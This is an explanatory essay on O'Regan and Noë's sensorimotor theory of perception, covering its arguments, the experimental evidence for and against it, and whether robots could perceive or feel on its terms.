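# O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor theory of perception and what it implies for machines

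## What do O'Regan and Noë say perceiving is?

According to the sensorimotor theory of perception, to perceive is to explore one's surroundings with a particular skill. The skill is knowing, without having to put it into words, how one's own movements change what the senses receive. The psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë gave the theory its best-known statement in a 2001 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, published with commentaries from other researchers and a reply. Noë developed the view in his 2004 book, *Action in Perception*, where he called it "the enactive approach". Both write mostly about human vision, but they mean the theory to hold for the other senses too, and the 2001 exchange included some remarks on robots.

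### The picture in the head

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, set out to replace an assumption that most vision scientists shared. On this view, light falling on the retina triggers signals to the brain, which builds an internal representation of the scene, something like a picture or a model. The person has the experience of seeing when this representation becomes active. The most obvious place for such a picture is the cortical maps, brain areas in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points on the retina.

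O'Regan and Noë do not deny that the maps exist or that they contain information about the world, but they argue that a map does not answer the central question of why activity in it should come with any experience. They make the same objection to proposals that add a special ingredient. Suppose neuroscientists found that a person is conscious of something exactly when certain groups of brain cells fire together, 40 to 70 times a second. One could still ask why firing in step should feel like anything, since many physical things oscillate in step and presumably feel nothing. Another proposal, which goes back to the physiologist Johannes Müller in 1838, is that seeing differs from hearing because the signals travel along different nerves to different parts of the cortex. This does not explain why one patch of cortex should give visual experiences and another auditory ones.

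This is a good objection, but critics can also raise it against whatever O'Regan and Noë propose instead. O'Regan and Noë think they can escape it by denying that experience is the sort of thing a mechanism generates. Their example is driving a Porsche. There is certainly something it is like to drive one, and it consists in how the car accelerates, corners and changes gear, together with the driver's confident knowledge that it will do these things. Nobody looks for a momentary inner sensation that is the Porsche feeling. They want to say the same about seeing a red wall. That is much harder to accept, and much of the argument over the theory is about whether to accept it.

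### Learning the controls

The theory's basic notion is the sensorimotor contingency, a lawful relation between a movement and the change in sensory input it produces. In an example from *Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Pak, 2023), a person finds out that a sponge is soft by squeezing it, and the softness lies in how the pressure on the fingers changes with the squeeze.

O'Regan and Noë introduce the idea with a story about a remote-controlled submersible exploring the wreck of the Titanic. A sea monster has mixed up the connections in the control cable. The engineers on the surface still have their screens, lights and dials, but the readings make no sense, and the levers no longer do what they used to. By pressing one lever after another and watching what changes, the engineers can gradually work out which levers steer the vessel, which lights belong to sensors on the hull and which to sensors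 on the robot arms.

The brain, the authors say, is in the position of these engineers. Nothing about a nerve impulse marks it as coming from an eye or an ear. What sets visual input apart is the way it changes when the body moves. (The story makes things a little easy for the brain, since the engineers already know that they have a vessel with cameras on it.)

Some of these contingencies depend on the sense organ. When the eyes turn, the image on the retina shifts and distorts in a way that depends on the shape of the eye. The image expands when the body moves forward and disappears during a blink. Blinking doesn't affect hearing, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other, and walking towards the source makes the sound louder while hardly altering its pitch. According to the theory, these contingencies account for the whole difference between seeing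 and hearing, so there is no need for a special visual essence in the nerves.

Other contingencies depend on the object. The outlines of a cube and a ball change differently as one walks around them. A hand can close around a small object and feel its front and back at once, whereas the eye sees one side at a time, from a particular distance. O'Regan and Noë identify the visual quality of a shape with the set of all the distortions the shape would undergo if it or the viewer moved. This set is infinite, but a finite set of laws could govern it, and O'Regan and Noë suggest that the brain codes a shape by those laws.

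Their best illustration is of someone looking at the middle of a long, straight, horizontal line. The line's image falls along a great arc on the inside of the eyeball. If the eye turns upwards, the image moves to a different, smaller arc, and the activity in the cortex changes from a packet that is fat in the middle to something thin and banana-shaped. To explain why the line still looks straight, a theorist who believes in inner pictures needs a mechanism to undo this distortion and another place in the brain for the corrected copy.

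If the eye moves along the line instead, every receptor that was on the image of the line is still on it afterwards, because a line slid along its own length coincides with itself. (O'Regan and Noë assume an infinitely long line for simplicity.) So the stimulation does not change. This would be true even if the retina were corrugated or the optic nerve were scrambled at random, because the line would still produce the same pattern before and after the movement. The brain could therefore detect that a line is straight without containing anything straight or having information about how it is wired.

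This shows that the information is available to a moving eye, but not that human brains pick it up in this way. O'Regan and Noë admit that few researchers had developed the idea when they wrote.

### What it takes to see

O'Regan and Noë say that a perceiver must have mastery of the sensorimotor contingencies, the lawful ways its input changes when it moves. Having input that changes in this way is not enough, because a camera on a swivelling mount has that too and does not see. They explain mastery with the example of a guided missile. If the missile turns left, the image of its target shifts to the right, and if it slows down, the image shrinks. A working guidance system is "tuned to" these relations and uses them to stay on course. In a broken system, the camera still delivers the image, but the system does not use it properly.

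In people, mastery is practical. Hardly anyone could describe how the outline of a curved surface changes as the eyes move across it, but people do expect what they see to change in familiar ways as they move. That is why the world seems to distort for a while when someone wearing a new prescription moves their head. What counts as mastery also depends on what the system is for. A missile's guidance system installed in a fairground ride would need to make the ride lunge and swerve in ways that would be faults in a missile.

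O'Regan and Noë say a perceiver must also be using this mastery at the time. Seeing a bottle means currently using what one knows about bottles. An adult has learned the contingencies for a great many things, but isn't using most of this knowledge at any moment. The missile may likewise store programs for following many types of aircraft, but it runs only the one that suits the plane ahead.

What O'Regan and Noë call visual awareness also requires the perceiver to use this exercise of mastery in planning, reasoning or speech. They describe a driver deep in conversation with a friend. The driver steers and brakes in response to the car in front, and so exercises mastery of the relevant contingencies, but does not notice that the car is red. As far as the redness goes, the driver is no better than an autopilot. The driver becomes aware of the colour, and in O'Regan and Noë's usage sees it,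 only when thinking about it or mentioning it. Awareness comes in degrees. For example, a driver waiting at a traffic light may not notice its redness but still realise, because the light is red, that the trip will take too long.

Some readers may well feel that the distracted driver did see the red car but paid it no attention. The philosophers Ned Block and David Chalmers distinguish having an experience from having information available for thought and report, and they hold that explaining the second does not explain the first. O'Regan and Noë reply that they are sceptical about experience understood in that way. The example of the driver therefore clarifies their definition but gives no independent reason to adopt it.

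### A light sensor on an arm

O'Regan and Noë describe a case in which the contingencies are simple enough to write down. Charles Lenay gave blind or blindfolded people a single light sensor to wear on the forefinger. The wearer hears a beep or feels a vibration only when the sensor points straight at a light source. The device is a much simpler version of the sensory substitution systems that turn camera images into touch for blind people. The wearer can find the light's direction by moving the finger sideways, and its distance by moving the finger in an arc while keeping it pointed at the light.

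To show how the distance comes in, the authors reproduce a diagram in which the sensor sits on the forearm of a jointed arm. The upper arm has length 1 and makes an angle a with the torso. The forearm makes an angle b with the upper arm, and the light is at a distance L. The sensor stays on target when

L = sin a − cos a · tan(a + b).

The formula follows from school geometry. The shoulder is at the origin, and the upper arm hangs down along one axis when a is 0. The light is on the other axis, straight ahead at shoulder height. The elbow is then at (cos a, sin a), and the line from the elbow to the light has slope (sin a − L)/cos a. The sensor points at the light when the forearm lies along this line, so tan(a + b) must equal that slope. Rearranging gives the formula. The diagram measures b the long way round the elbow, so b decreases as the elbow opens.

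Suppose the light is at L = 2. When the upper arm hangs down, b has to be about 5.176 radians, which leaves the elbow bent to about 63 degrees. If the wearer then raises the upper arm by 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), b must fall by 0.440, to about 4.736, to keep the beep going. The elbow therefore has to open by about 25 degrees. If the light is at L = 5, the same movement of the upper arm requires b to fall by 0.506, from about 4.910 to 4.404, so the elbow has to open by about 29 degrees.

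The beep is the same in both cases, so a single beep isn't enough to determine the distance. The distance is determined by the rule that relates the two joint angles while the beep lasts. (A surveyor who knew both angles, the length of the arm, and that the light was straight ahead could calculate L from one posture, but the beep would only confirm that the sensor was on target.) In a real body, the angles reach the brain as complicated patterns of activity in many nerve fibres. O'Regan and Noë say this changes nothing essential because, as with the straight line, the same law applies however the nervous system encodes the angles.

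The formula also shows that in such a simple device, the amount of elbow movement separates near lights from middling ones fairly well but hardly separates middling from distant ones. For a light at L = 10, b must drop by about 0.508, almost the same as at L = 5.

O'Regan and Noë report that wearers soon stop noticing the beeps or vibrations and sense objects out in front of them, even while the device is silent. It does not matter where on the body the vibration is. If this is right, the wearer's sense of an object cannot consist in current sensations, because sometimes there are none. O'Regan and Noë conclude that it comes from the wearer's ability to change their sensations by moving. They give no figures for these reports, though, and the formula alone shows only what a wearer could learn from moving the arm.

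### The world as an outside memory

If there is no detailed picture in the head, it is puzzling that a street or a room seems to be there all at once and in full detail. O'Regan (1992) had already proposed, in *Solving the "real" mysteries of visual perception*, that the outside world serves as a kind of memory store, which a person consults by looking. The brain does not need to copy the scene, because the scene stays put and a person can see any part of it by moving their eyes.

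O'Regan and Noë compare seeing with remembering. A person sitting in an office knows what the kitchen at home looks like without thinking about it and can recall it at will. They say vision works the same way, except that the information is stored in the outside world. They also borrow a joke about the refrigerator light, which seems to be always on because it is on whenever anyone opens the door to check. Similarly, the whole scene seems to be in view because any part of it comes into view when someone looks to check.

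Vision has a further advantage over memory in that the visual system is very sensitive to sudden changes, so a flicker or a movement draws attention. People can forget a Latin noun overnight without noticing, but they usually notice when something in the visual field moves. This gives them the feeling of monitoring the whole scene. O'Regan and Noë contrast this with standing with one's back to a precipice. One knows that it is there and that one could turn and look, but its presence is much less vivid than when one is looking into it. The idea of an outside memory also led to the experiments on change blindness, in which people fail to notice large changes in a picture.

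O'Regan and Noë use the same reasoning to dissolve the old problem of why the world does not seem to jump when the eyes do, several times a second. On their view, to see an object as stationary is to know that its image will slide one way across the retina if the eye moves left and the other way if it moves right. If the image failed to slide, the object would not look stationary. Theorists had looked for a mechanism that shifts each new snapshot into place on an inner screen, but the sensorimotor view needs no such mechanism because it holds that there is no inner screen.

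O'Regan and Noë waver somewhat on what the word "see" covers. In 1992 O'Regan called the impression of a rich visual world a kind of illusion. In their 2001 article, he and Noë say that in one sense people see only what they are currently processing, but also that people really do see the whole scene, because all of it is available to them. Later in the article they distinguish being aware of a particular feature from being poised to become aware of it, which makes the two claims compatible. But being poised to become aware of everything in a room is less than most people mean when they say they see the whole room.

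Dreams are an awkward case, since a dreamer seems to see things but has no outside store to consult. O'Regan and Noë answer that a dream can seem like a picture without there being a picture in the brain. They add that details in dreams are unstable, so that the writing on a card is different each time the dreamer looks. This answer deals well enough with the inner picture, but it largely leaves open what contingencies a dreamer, lying still with closed eyes, could be exploring.

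### The book in the next room

It is hard to explain the presence of things by what one could do to look at them, because someone who has left a book on a desk next door also knows what movements would bring it into view, yet does not see it. In their reply to the commentators, O'Regan and Noë compare this book with one on a table in front of the perceiver, and introduce two properties to distinguish the cases.

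They call the first property bodiliness: moving one's body changes the sensory input from the object. If the perceiver blinks, leans over or waves a hand in front of the book on the table, the input from it changes, but these movements don't affect the input from the book in the next room. The second property, grabbiness, is that a sudden change in the object automatically draws attention to it. If a mouse nudges the book on the table, the perceiver's eyes flick towards it, but the perceiver wouldn't notice a mouse quietly dragging the other book off its desk.

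These two properties distinguish perceiving from merely thinking of something rather well, and they explain why the precipice behind one's back feels less present than the one in view. O'Regan and Noë also use them to help explain four features that they take to characterise visual experience: it is visual rather than tactile, it forces itself on the perceiver, it seems continuous, and it resists description. It is visual because it involves contingencies typical of the eyes. Bodiliness and grabbiness make it forceful. They also make it seem continuous, because the perceiver meets the object again at every glance and any change in the object would draw the perceiver's attention. It resists description because the laws that link thousands of motor nerves to thousands of sensory fibres are far too complicated to state, just as a cyclist cannot state how to balance.

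They conclude that the theory explains why there is an experience at all, to the extent that these qualities make up the experience. But the qualities may not make up all of it. Stevan Harnad, the journal's editor, had objected that what a person sees is felt as well as registered, processed and acted upon, so a sensorimotor theory must still explain why the processing is felt. O'Regan and Noë answer that once they have explained the four qualities, nothing is left to explain. Their list will persuade someone who already suspects this, but I see nothing in it that would force someone who shares Harnad's objection to give it up.

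### What *Action in Perception* adds

Noë's book keeps the theory but makes touch the model for perceiving, as Noë (2006) explains in *Précis of Action in Perception*. A blind person who taps around a cluttered room with a cane learns its layout bit by bit, by moving. No single sensation is the feel of a rectangle. A person discovers that a box is rectangular by running a hand along an edge, meeting a corner and turning. Noë observes that people tend to think of vision as being like photography instead, so that one opens one's eyes and receives a sharp, complete image. On that view, movement only gets the eyes to the right spot, as carrying a camera does for a photograph, and contributes nothing further.

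The comparison between sight and touch is older than the book. In the 1960s Donald MacKay, whom O'Regan and Noë name as their main inspiration, described a blind person holding a bottle. The hand touches only parts of the bottle, and even those sensations fade if the hand keeps still. Yet the person feels a whole bottle, because they know what would happen if they slid their hand up to the neck or down to the label.

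Noë concludes from the comparison that sensorimotor knowledge is part of what perceiving is, and not merely one of its causes. A boxer's training makes a punch effective, but the punch would be just as effective if the boxer had learned it some other way. Noë denies that perception is related to bodily skill in this way. He also rejects the idea that seeing simply is building a representation in the brain, though he does not deny that the brain contains representations, or even that perception may need them.

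In *Précis of Action In Perception*, Noë (2008) argues that people don't have to move in order to see, but they do have to understand how the input would change if they moved. He points out that people can see something in a flash too short for any movement.

The same essay describes what Noë calls the problem of perceptual presence. Someone looking at a tomato has a sense of a whole, solid tomato, although its far side is out of sight. It does not seem to them that they are guessing about the far side or seeing through the tomato. Noë's solution is that the far side is present because it is accessible. The perceiver has practical knowledge that a small movement of the head would begin to bring it into view. Noë is applying the idea of the outside memory, which explained the apparent richness of a whole scene, to a single object.

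A related puzzle is that a plate seen at an angle looks round but also, in some sense, elliptical. Philosophers who believe in sense data, mental items that come between the perceiver and the world, conclude that we are directly aware of an elliptical item in the mind. Some of their opponents, the naive realists, deny that the plate looks elliptical in any sense. Noë thinks each side is partly right. He holds that perception presents both how things are and how they look from where the perceiver is. The elliptical look is a fact about the plate's spatial relation to that place, not a mental item, and anyone standing there could perceive it. A perceiver who understands how this look would change with movement sees by means of it that the plate is round.

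Noë goes further and argues that even the facing side of the tomato is never given all at once, because the eyes have to scan it and attention has to pick out one part or another. In his phrase, content is "virtual all the way in". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' reviewer finds this one of the least satisfying parts of *Action in Perception*. The reviewer held a cherry tomato far enough away to fit into the centre of the visual field, and reports that its surface seemed fully present at a glance. Some parts of a larger tomato were less distinct, but they were still presented. This objection seems right, and Noë could probably concede it without giving up his account of the far side.

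The reviewer's other, deeper worry concerns the Ames room, a lopsided room that looks rectangular from one particular spot. Noë explains the illusion by saying that the viewer draws on the wrong sensorimotor expectations. But then how the room looks is determined by what the viewer expects to happen, not by what would actually happen. An expectation seems to be something inside the viewer that represents how things are now and how they would change. If so, Noë's explanation brings back internal representation, as a set of expectations rather than a picture.

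Noë later also emphasized the viewer's role, remarking in *The enactive approach* (2021) that a better name for the view would be "sensorimotor knowledge enactivism", since knowledge of the contingencies explains perceiving, rather than the mere fact that they hold. He still resists treating this knowledge as a process in the brain. He compares perceiving to a habit, which belongs to the whole animal even when the animal doesn't deliberately control it or notice it.

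## Does the evidence from human perception support the theory?

O'Regan and Noë cite many experiments but warn that these do not test the theory in the everyday sense, because they regard it as a general framework that nobody can verify directly. They allow that each finding may have its own local explanation, and claim only that their framework lets one see all the findings from a single viewpoint. They compare themselves to Michael Faraday, who gave up looking for a mechanism by which forces act at a distance and redefined force in terms of fields. Their claim is modest, so the findings support the theory only to the extent that the rival explanations are worse. The theory also has a few consequences that its rivals do not predict, and the most surprising of them concerns colour.

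### Missing what is in plain view

In the experiments on change blindness, people looked at a picture of a natural scene in which something large kept changing. An object might move, change colour, or vanish and come back. Such a sudden change would normally draw attention at once, but the experimenters masked it by making the whole picture flicker at that moment, by timing the change to coincide with a blink or an eye movement, or by splashing a few blotches elsewhere on the picture, like mud on a windscreen. Observers then had great difficulty finding the change. Eye recordings showed that they could look straight at it and still miss it.

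O'Regan and Noë also describe a study in which eight experienced commercial pilots landed a simulated aircraft in poor visibility, with flight information projected onto the windscreen. On two landings, a large jet was on the runway directly ahead. Two of the pilots did not see it either time and landed through it, and they were incredulous when they watched the video.

A defender of detailed inner representations can answer that people register both versions of a picture but do not compare them. Prinz (2006) makes this reply in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception* and cites an experiment in which people failed to notice that a volleyball had replaced a basketball. When they had to guess afterwards, they accurately identified the kind of ball they had seen first, so they must have stored that detail. Noë accepts this finding.

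The reply works less well for Jeremy Wolfe's search task, which doesn't involve comparing two pictures. People searched the same unchanging display for one target after another, up to 350 times, without getting any faster. They were faster when they had memorised the display and could no longer see it. So they could hold the display in memory, but apparently did not use that memory while they could look at the display. This fits the idea of the world as an outside memory very well.

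But all these experiments concern how much of a scene people store and use, not their knowledge of how movement changes sensory input. A theorist could accept that the brain keeps only a rough sketch of the scene and still hold that seeing consists in having that sketch.

### Seeing through the skin

Tactile vision devices provide more direct evidence about movement. A camera controls a grid of vibrators on the user's back or another patch of skin, turning the image into a pattern of touches. The grids are coarse, at most about 20 vibrators on a side. In the first trials the camera stood still, and blind users mostly failed to identify the objects in front of it. They succeeded only when they could move the camera themselves, and then began to perceive objects as out in front of them. O'Regan and Noë call this an empirical verification of the mainstay of their theory.

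They also report that trained users could easily switch the vibrators from the back to the forehead. One grid had a wide gap over the spine, but users perceived no gap in the scene. When someone moved the zoom control on one man's camera, the man threw his head back and raised his arms as if to ward off an approaching object, even though the vibrators were on his back.

Comparing a still camera with a moving one doesn't show whether movement itself matters, because a moving camera also provides many more views of an object. Richard Held and Alan Hein separated the two factors in 1963 with a pair of kittens. One kitten walked around while a harness carried the other along with it, so that both received the same visual stimulation. Noë reports that only the kitten that moved itself developed normal depth perception. Prinz replies that the carried kitten could see when the experimenters released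 it, that it recovered quickly, and that it may only have lacked practice in using sight to guide its paws. He also says that nobody has replicated the study.

Prinz also doubts that users of the tactile devices experience anything visual. A person can feel the road through the wheels of a car, or sense the distance of a flame by its heat, and these experiences are still tactile. A smoke alarm alerts people to smoke without making them smell it. He suspects that users make quick, automatic inferences from touch to the positions of objects. O'Regan and Noë insist that the users do see, though without colour or stereo vision and with very poor resolution. The dispute is partly about the word "see", but O'Regan and Noë cannot treat it as purely verbal, because they hold that sensorimotor contingencies account for the whole difference between seeing and touching. A user blind from birth cannot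 settle the matter by comparing the two.

Some people with retinal implants lost their sight later in life, so they can compare artificial vision with the natural sight they remember. Erickson-Davis and Korzybska (2021), in *What do blind people “see” with retinal prostheses?*, found that implant users' experience did not transform over time. The users got better at interpreting the signals by using deliberate techniques, which remained tiring. In *What it is to see*, a Stanford thesis, Erickson-Davis reports that this artificial vision is fundamentally different from the natural sight users remember, and attributes this partly to the theory of vision that guided the devices' design.

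These findings fit Prinz's account better than O'Regan and Noë's, since practice improved the users' inferences without changing their experience. The theory's defenders could answer that an implant may give its user few stable contingencies to master. Even in the visual cortex, according to UCSB's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant*, stimulating one electrode does not reliably produce one spot of light, because electrodes interact and the brain's responses vary over time. A newer cortical implant adjusts to those responses, and Neuroscience News' *AI-Driven Brain Implant Brings “Two-Way” Artificial Vision Closer to Reality* reports that two blind volunteers used it to recognise shapes, movement and letters. It would be useful to know whether practice changes their experience or, again, only makes them better at interpreting it.

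### Goggles that turn the world round

Since the 1890s, a few people have worn goggles that turn the visual world upside down or swap left and right. At first they can hardly get about. After a few days they manage, and after about two weeks they say the world seems normal again. O'Regan and Noë are most interested in what happens in between, because people adapt piecemeal. After 18 days in goggles that swapped left and right, a man named Grill saw cars driving on the correct side of the road, but their number plates still looked like mirror writing. Another man, on his eighth day, saw a chair on both sides of him at once, though it looked rather ghostly on the side where it was actually touching him.

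Some people who wear left-right reversing goggles come to see a car the right way round while its number plate still looks reversed. A single inner picture could hardly show both. According to O'Regan and Noë, the wearers are relearning separate skills, such as reading and reaching, at different speeds. A defender of internal representations could agree that there is no single picture but say that the brain has several representations, which adapt separately.

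Noë makes the bolder claim that goggles initially cause "experiential blindness", a failure to see despite normal stimulation of the eyes, because the wearer's sensorimotor knowledge no longer applies. One wearer described trucks bending and houses toppling as he moved his head. When he took the goggles off after adapting, he experienced the same kind of chaos, although light was again reaching his eyes normally.

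Prinz answers that the wearers never report being blind. They see an inverted but otherwise normal scene when they stand still, and they use what they see to correct their aim when they throw something. He explains the distortions by supposing that people constantly form visual images of what they are about to see. In goggles these predictions are wrong, so the scene seems to lurch. The same explanation works equally well for the distortions people see after taking the goggles off. But it also supports much of Noë's position, since the predictions are about how the view will change as the person moves. The remaining dispute is whether such predictions are part of the experience or merely affect it.

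Prinz also doubts that the scene ever comes to look normal again. People learn to comb their hair in a mirror without the reflection coming to look as if it were on top of their heads, and goggle wearers may likewise learn to reach left for what still looks to be on the right. He points out that studies of adaptation to prisms found the crucial changes in brain areas concerned with the body, and none in the visual cortex. Grill's number plates fit this view, but other reports fit it badly. In one, a candle looked upside down until someone lit it, and then it looked upright. O'Regan and Noë have just as much trouble explaining this, because lighting a candle does not alter how the wearer's movements affect the image. The wearer seems to have drawn on knowledge of flames.

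Noë's other example of experiential blindness is people born with cataracts who have them removed as adults and at first see only a confusing blur. He admits that their sensations may themselves be abnormal, since the visual system may not have developed properly, so he relies more on the example of the goggles. Aizawa objected in *Understanding the embodiment of perception* (2006) that Noë's cases are only sensory deficits. Even Nivedita Gangopadhyay, who defends a close interdependence of perception and action in *Experiential blindness revisited* (2010), concedes there that such objections expose limitations in Noë's theory.

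### Changing a colour by moving the eyes

The theory's riskiest prediction follows from its account of colour. A yellowish pigment over the centre of the retina absorbs up to half of the short-wavelength light, and the cells that respond to colour become sparse further out. The stimulation from a red patch therefore changes in a characteristic way when the eyes move off it. For O'Regan and Noë, experiencing red is exercising one's knowledge of such changes. They predicted that if a computer made a patch red whenever a person looked directly at it and green whenever the person looked away, then after enough training the person would see red in the centre of the visual field and green at the edge as the same colour. Nobody had yet done exactly this experiment.

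Bompas and O'Regan (2006) tried a milder manipulation in *More evidence for sensorimotor adaptation in color perception*, showing people a red spot whenever they moved their eyes left and a green one whenever they moved them right. Afterwards, people judged spots on the left to be greener and spots on the right to be redder than before. The experimenters ruled out retinal fatigue and eye position, as opposed to eye movement, as explanations. But they reported the size of the shift in units that have little perceptual meaning.

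Richters and Eskew (2009), in *Quantifying the effect of natural and arbitrary sensorimotor contingencies on chromatic judgments*, repeated the experiment with a better measure. Fifteen people did 400 training trials, in which they had to look at both the red and green spots to say whether they had the same shape. Before and after training, they compared the colours of two yellowish spots, one sometimes tinged with red or green. The point at which the two spots looked the same colour to them shifted by 0.39 standard deviations of their own judgements. If the judgements follow a bell curve, someone who had answered "redder" half the time for a given pair would now give that answer about 65 per cent of the time.

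The screen turned out to be very slightly redder on the left, so Richters and Eskew had to check that people were not just getting over an initial bias. They trained ten others with the colours swapped, and the shift reversed, to −0.40. When seven people learned to associate blue with looking up and yellow with looking down, the shift was 0.55.

The change is in the direction O'Regan and Noë would expect, because a red on the left and a green on the right would come to look slightly more alike. But it is tiny. In the first experiment it was 0.004 units of contrast, only about 0.7 per cent of the roughly 0.57 units between the red and green used in training. Richters and Eskew reasonably find even this impressive, given that 40 minutes of training followed a lifetime in which colour had nothing to do with the direction of gaze. A longer experiment might produce a much larger change, or the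 effect might level off. One result from before training did not help the theory. People who had spent years looking up at a blue sky should have judged spots above them to be yellower, but they judged them to be bluer. Richters and Eskew suggest that the link between looking up and seeing blue may be too weak around Boston, where yellowish ceiling lights are also common.

To test whether the effect needs action, they had another fifteen people look steadily at the centre of the screen while a high tone accompanied red spots and a low tone green ones. After 1,000 pairings the shift was 0.03, which was not statistically different from zero. This suggests that eye movements have an effect that sounds do not, although the training task and the size and position of the spots also differed.

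Action may not be the only thing that can have this effect. In the McCollough effect, which Richters and Eskew mention as a parallel, people view stripes of one orientation in one colour and stripes of another orientation in a second colour. Colourless stripes then look tinged with a colour that depends on their orientation. Here colour vision adapts to a visual pattern rather than a movement, and perhaps it can adjust to a change of gaze in the same way. The experiments show that eye movements can influence judgements of colour, but they do not establish that red is made up of knowledge about eye movements.

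### Cause or constituent?

Prinz likewise argues that none of Noë's evidence is enough, because showing that a change in sensorimotor knowledge alters experience does not show that the knowledge is part of the experience, as Noë's theory requires. In his example, a motion-sensitive lamp lights up only when something moves, but its brightness does not consist of movement. Similarly, seeing a speaker's lips can change which syllable one hears, but nobody concludes that hearing is partly visual.

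If the theory is right, differences in experience should go with differences in what a perceiver can do. Prinz doubts that they do, since two perfumes can smell different even though people sniff them in the same way and like them equally. Clark and Toribio (2001), in *Sensorimotor chauvinism?*, praise most of O'Regan and Noë's account but question whether every difference in sensorimotor contingencies makes a difference to conscious visual experience. Two people with slightly differently shaped eyes, for example, have slightly different contingencies, and it would be odd if a straight line had to look different to them for that reason alone. O'Regan and Noë could reply that only the broader laws matter, but they would then need a principled way to choose those laws.

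In *Visual experience and motor action*, Clark argues against the assumption that conscious visual experience directly guides fine movements. D.F., a patient whom Noë himself discusses, could not judge the width of a block by eye, but when she reached for the same kind of block, her finger and thumb opened to the right width. Patients with the opposite problem, optic ataxia, can report where an object is but cannot reach for it accurately.

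Noë replies that his theory has never required perception to guide action. It requires perceivers to understand how their sensory input varies with movement, and someone who reaches badly may still understand this. The reply is consistent, but it makes this knowledge harder to locate in the brain. Prinz argues that the brain areas known to relate sight to action work outside awareness, and that there is no evidence for Noë's suggestion that the areas involved in conscious vision also coordinate action.

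### Seeing while paralysed

Paralysis seems to offer a cleaner test, and Aizawa has used it to argue against the view that perceiving is a kind of bodily action. Noë says that paralysed people see because they still understand how movement would change their sensory input. Most of them can also move their eyes and head. But he also sees strong evidence that paralysis of the eyes themselves would cause blindness, because an image fades when experimenters hold it still on the retina. Prinz points out that people see such an image perfectly well at first.

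In *Visual experiences during paralysis* (2011), Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues studied six volunteers who were awake while a drug paralysed all their muscles, including those of the eyes. The investigators held their eyelids open. The volunteers' vision seemed normal, except that one had contact lenses that slipped and another reported that some areas partly faded. The sessions were short, so the result does not show what months of stillness would do, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that eyes must move to see.

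When the volunteers tried to move their eyes in the dark, four of the six saw a point of light move in the direction they were trying to look, and three could make it trace circles and triangles. This would make sense if people expect the image to slide across the retina when they try to turn their eyes. When the image stays still, the light seems to have moved with their gaze. In a lit room, however, five of the six saw no movement when they tried to look sideways, although the image had stayed still on the retina there too. Whitham and colleagues suggest that the brain combines a copy of the eye-movement command with signals from the eyes, and that a full, steady scene outweighs the command. O'Regan and Noë would reject this explanation because it relies on an internal model.

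Noë can accept that the volunteers saw, because they had spent their lives learning how eye movements change what one sees, and a drug does not erase that knowledge. But this reply makes the theory harder to refute. O'Regan and Noë require perceivers to be using their mastery at the time. In most people, one can look for signs of this in how they move and what surprises them, but a paralysed person cannot act. Asking them to state what they know would not settle it either. *Defending Noe's Enactive Theory of Perception* (Keefer, 2009) explains that Noë denies this knowledge is propositional. If the only reason to think that paralysed people are using the knowledge is that they see, then no paralysed person could be a counterexample.

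One source of independent evidence is attempted movement, which can reveal an expectation even when the eye stays still, as with the light in the dark. Another is people who had little chance to acquire sensorimotor knowledge. Noë says that perception without the relevant bodily skills would undercut his view, and Prinz cites a 2002 study of infants with muscle atrophy, whose visual understanding of space was unimpaired. This is evidence against any version of the theory on which walking and reaching are essential, but much weaker evidence against one on which eye movements are enough, unless the infants' eyes were also still. A person who had never been able to move even their eyes would be a better test, though it would be very difficult to find out what they saw.

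## Could a robot perceive by learning how its movements change its sensations?

O'Regan and Noë's first example of mastery is a missile's guidance system, so a machine can have at least part of what their theory says perceiving requires. But they say that a creature, "or a machine for that matter", is visually aware of something only if it also uses its mastery in thought and planning. The missile uses its mastery only to chase the aeroplane, so on their account it isn't visually aware of the aeroplane, just as a driver can brake for a red car without noticing that it is red.

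### The robot that plays ping-pong

Clark and Toribio described a robot that plays ping-pong using visual input, learns its own sensorimotor contingencies, and uses what it has learned to pursue simple goals, such as winning but not by too many points. Ping-pong robots already existed, and they cite one from 1988. They thought it implausible that the robot they described had even a modest visual experience. Someone could therefore accept the whole theory as an account of how visual experiences get their content and still ask why there is any experience at all.

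O'Regan and Noë agree about the robot but say their theory predicts this, because the robot is far too simple. It lacks the intentions, thoughts, concepts and language that would make it sensible to attribute experiences to it, and its mastery is crude compared with an animal's. A better robot would know its sensorimotor contingencies and use that knowledge to plan and act. Its body would also give its dealings with objects bodiliness (its movements would change its input) and grabbiness (sudden changes in objects would seize its attention). O'Regan and Noë say that there would be something it is like for this robot to perceive, and that the robot would agree.

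The robot's agreement is weak evidence, since an engineer could program a much simpler machine to say the same. The appeal to simplicity also raises a problem for O'Regan and Noë. They had asked why brain cells firing in step should feel like anything, and one can ask the same about having more concepts or more complicated contingencies. They would have to rely on their answer to Harnad, that nothing is left to explain once they have accounted for the qualities of experience. Anyone who accepts that answer can conclude that a sufficiently sophisticated robot sees, but anyone who rejects it will not be convinced by improvements to the ping-pong robot.

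### Robots with unfamiliar bodies

Clark and Toribio doubt whether every small difference in contingencies matters to experience, and their doubt also applies to robots. They call the view that every such difference matters "sensorimotor chauvinism", and give the example of a being whose eyes jump from point to point slightly faster than ours.

O'Regan and Noë say that whether something counts as seeing depends on the level of detail. Tactile vision devices work through the skin, and in detail using one is nothing like using eyes. But some of the same laws hold at a coarser level, so they count it as a kind of seeing. A robot with a camera could qualify in the same way, despite being made of metal and silicon, because they hold that only the pattern of contingencies matters.

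However, O'Regan and Noë accept part of the charge. They say that only a creature with a body like ours could have the same relations between movement and input, so physical differences do bring differences in experience. They disagree here with classical functionalists, who think that a mind depends on how its states are organised and could in principle exist in very different hardware. On O'Regan and Noë's view, a robot on wheels with cameras facing in all directions could not have human visual experience, whatever its program, though it might have visual experience of its own. It is less clear what they should say about a robot that finds its way by sonar, since they give no rule for how coarsely to compare relations between movement and input.

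### O'Regan's robot that feels

O'Regan later argued that engineers could in principle build a robot that feels. In his chapter *How to Build Consciousness into a Robot* (2007), he discusses the philosophers' distinction between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness, or "raw feel". He sees no logical obstacle to building access consciousness, because it is a cognitive capacity that shows up in behaviour. In a 2012 article in *Minds and Machines*, *How to Build a Robot that is Conscious and Feels*, he argued that the sensorimotor approach removes the special difficulty about feel. Engineers would still have to give the robot access consciousness and a self, which he considers very difficult but not logically impossible.

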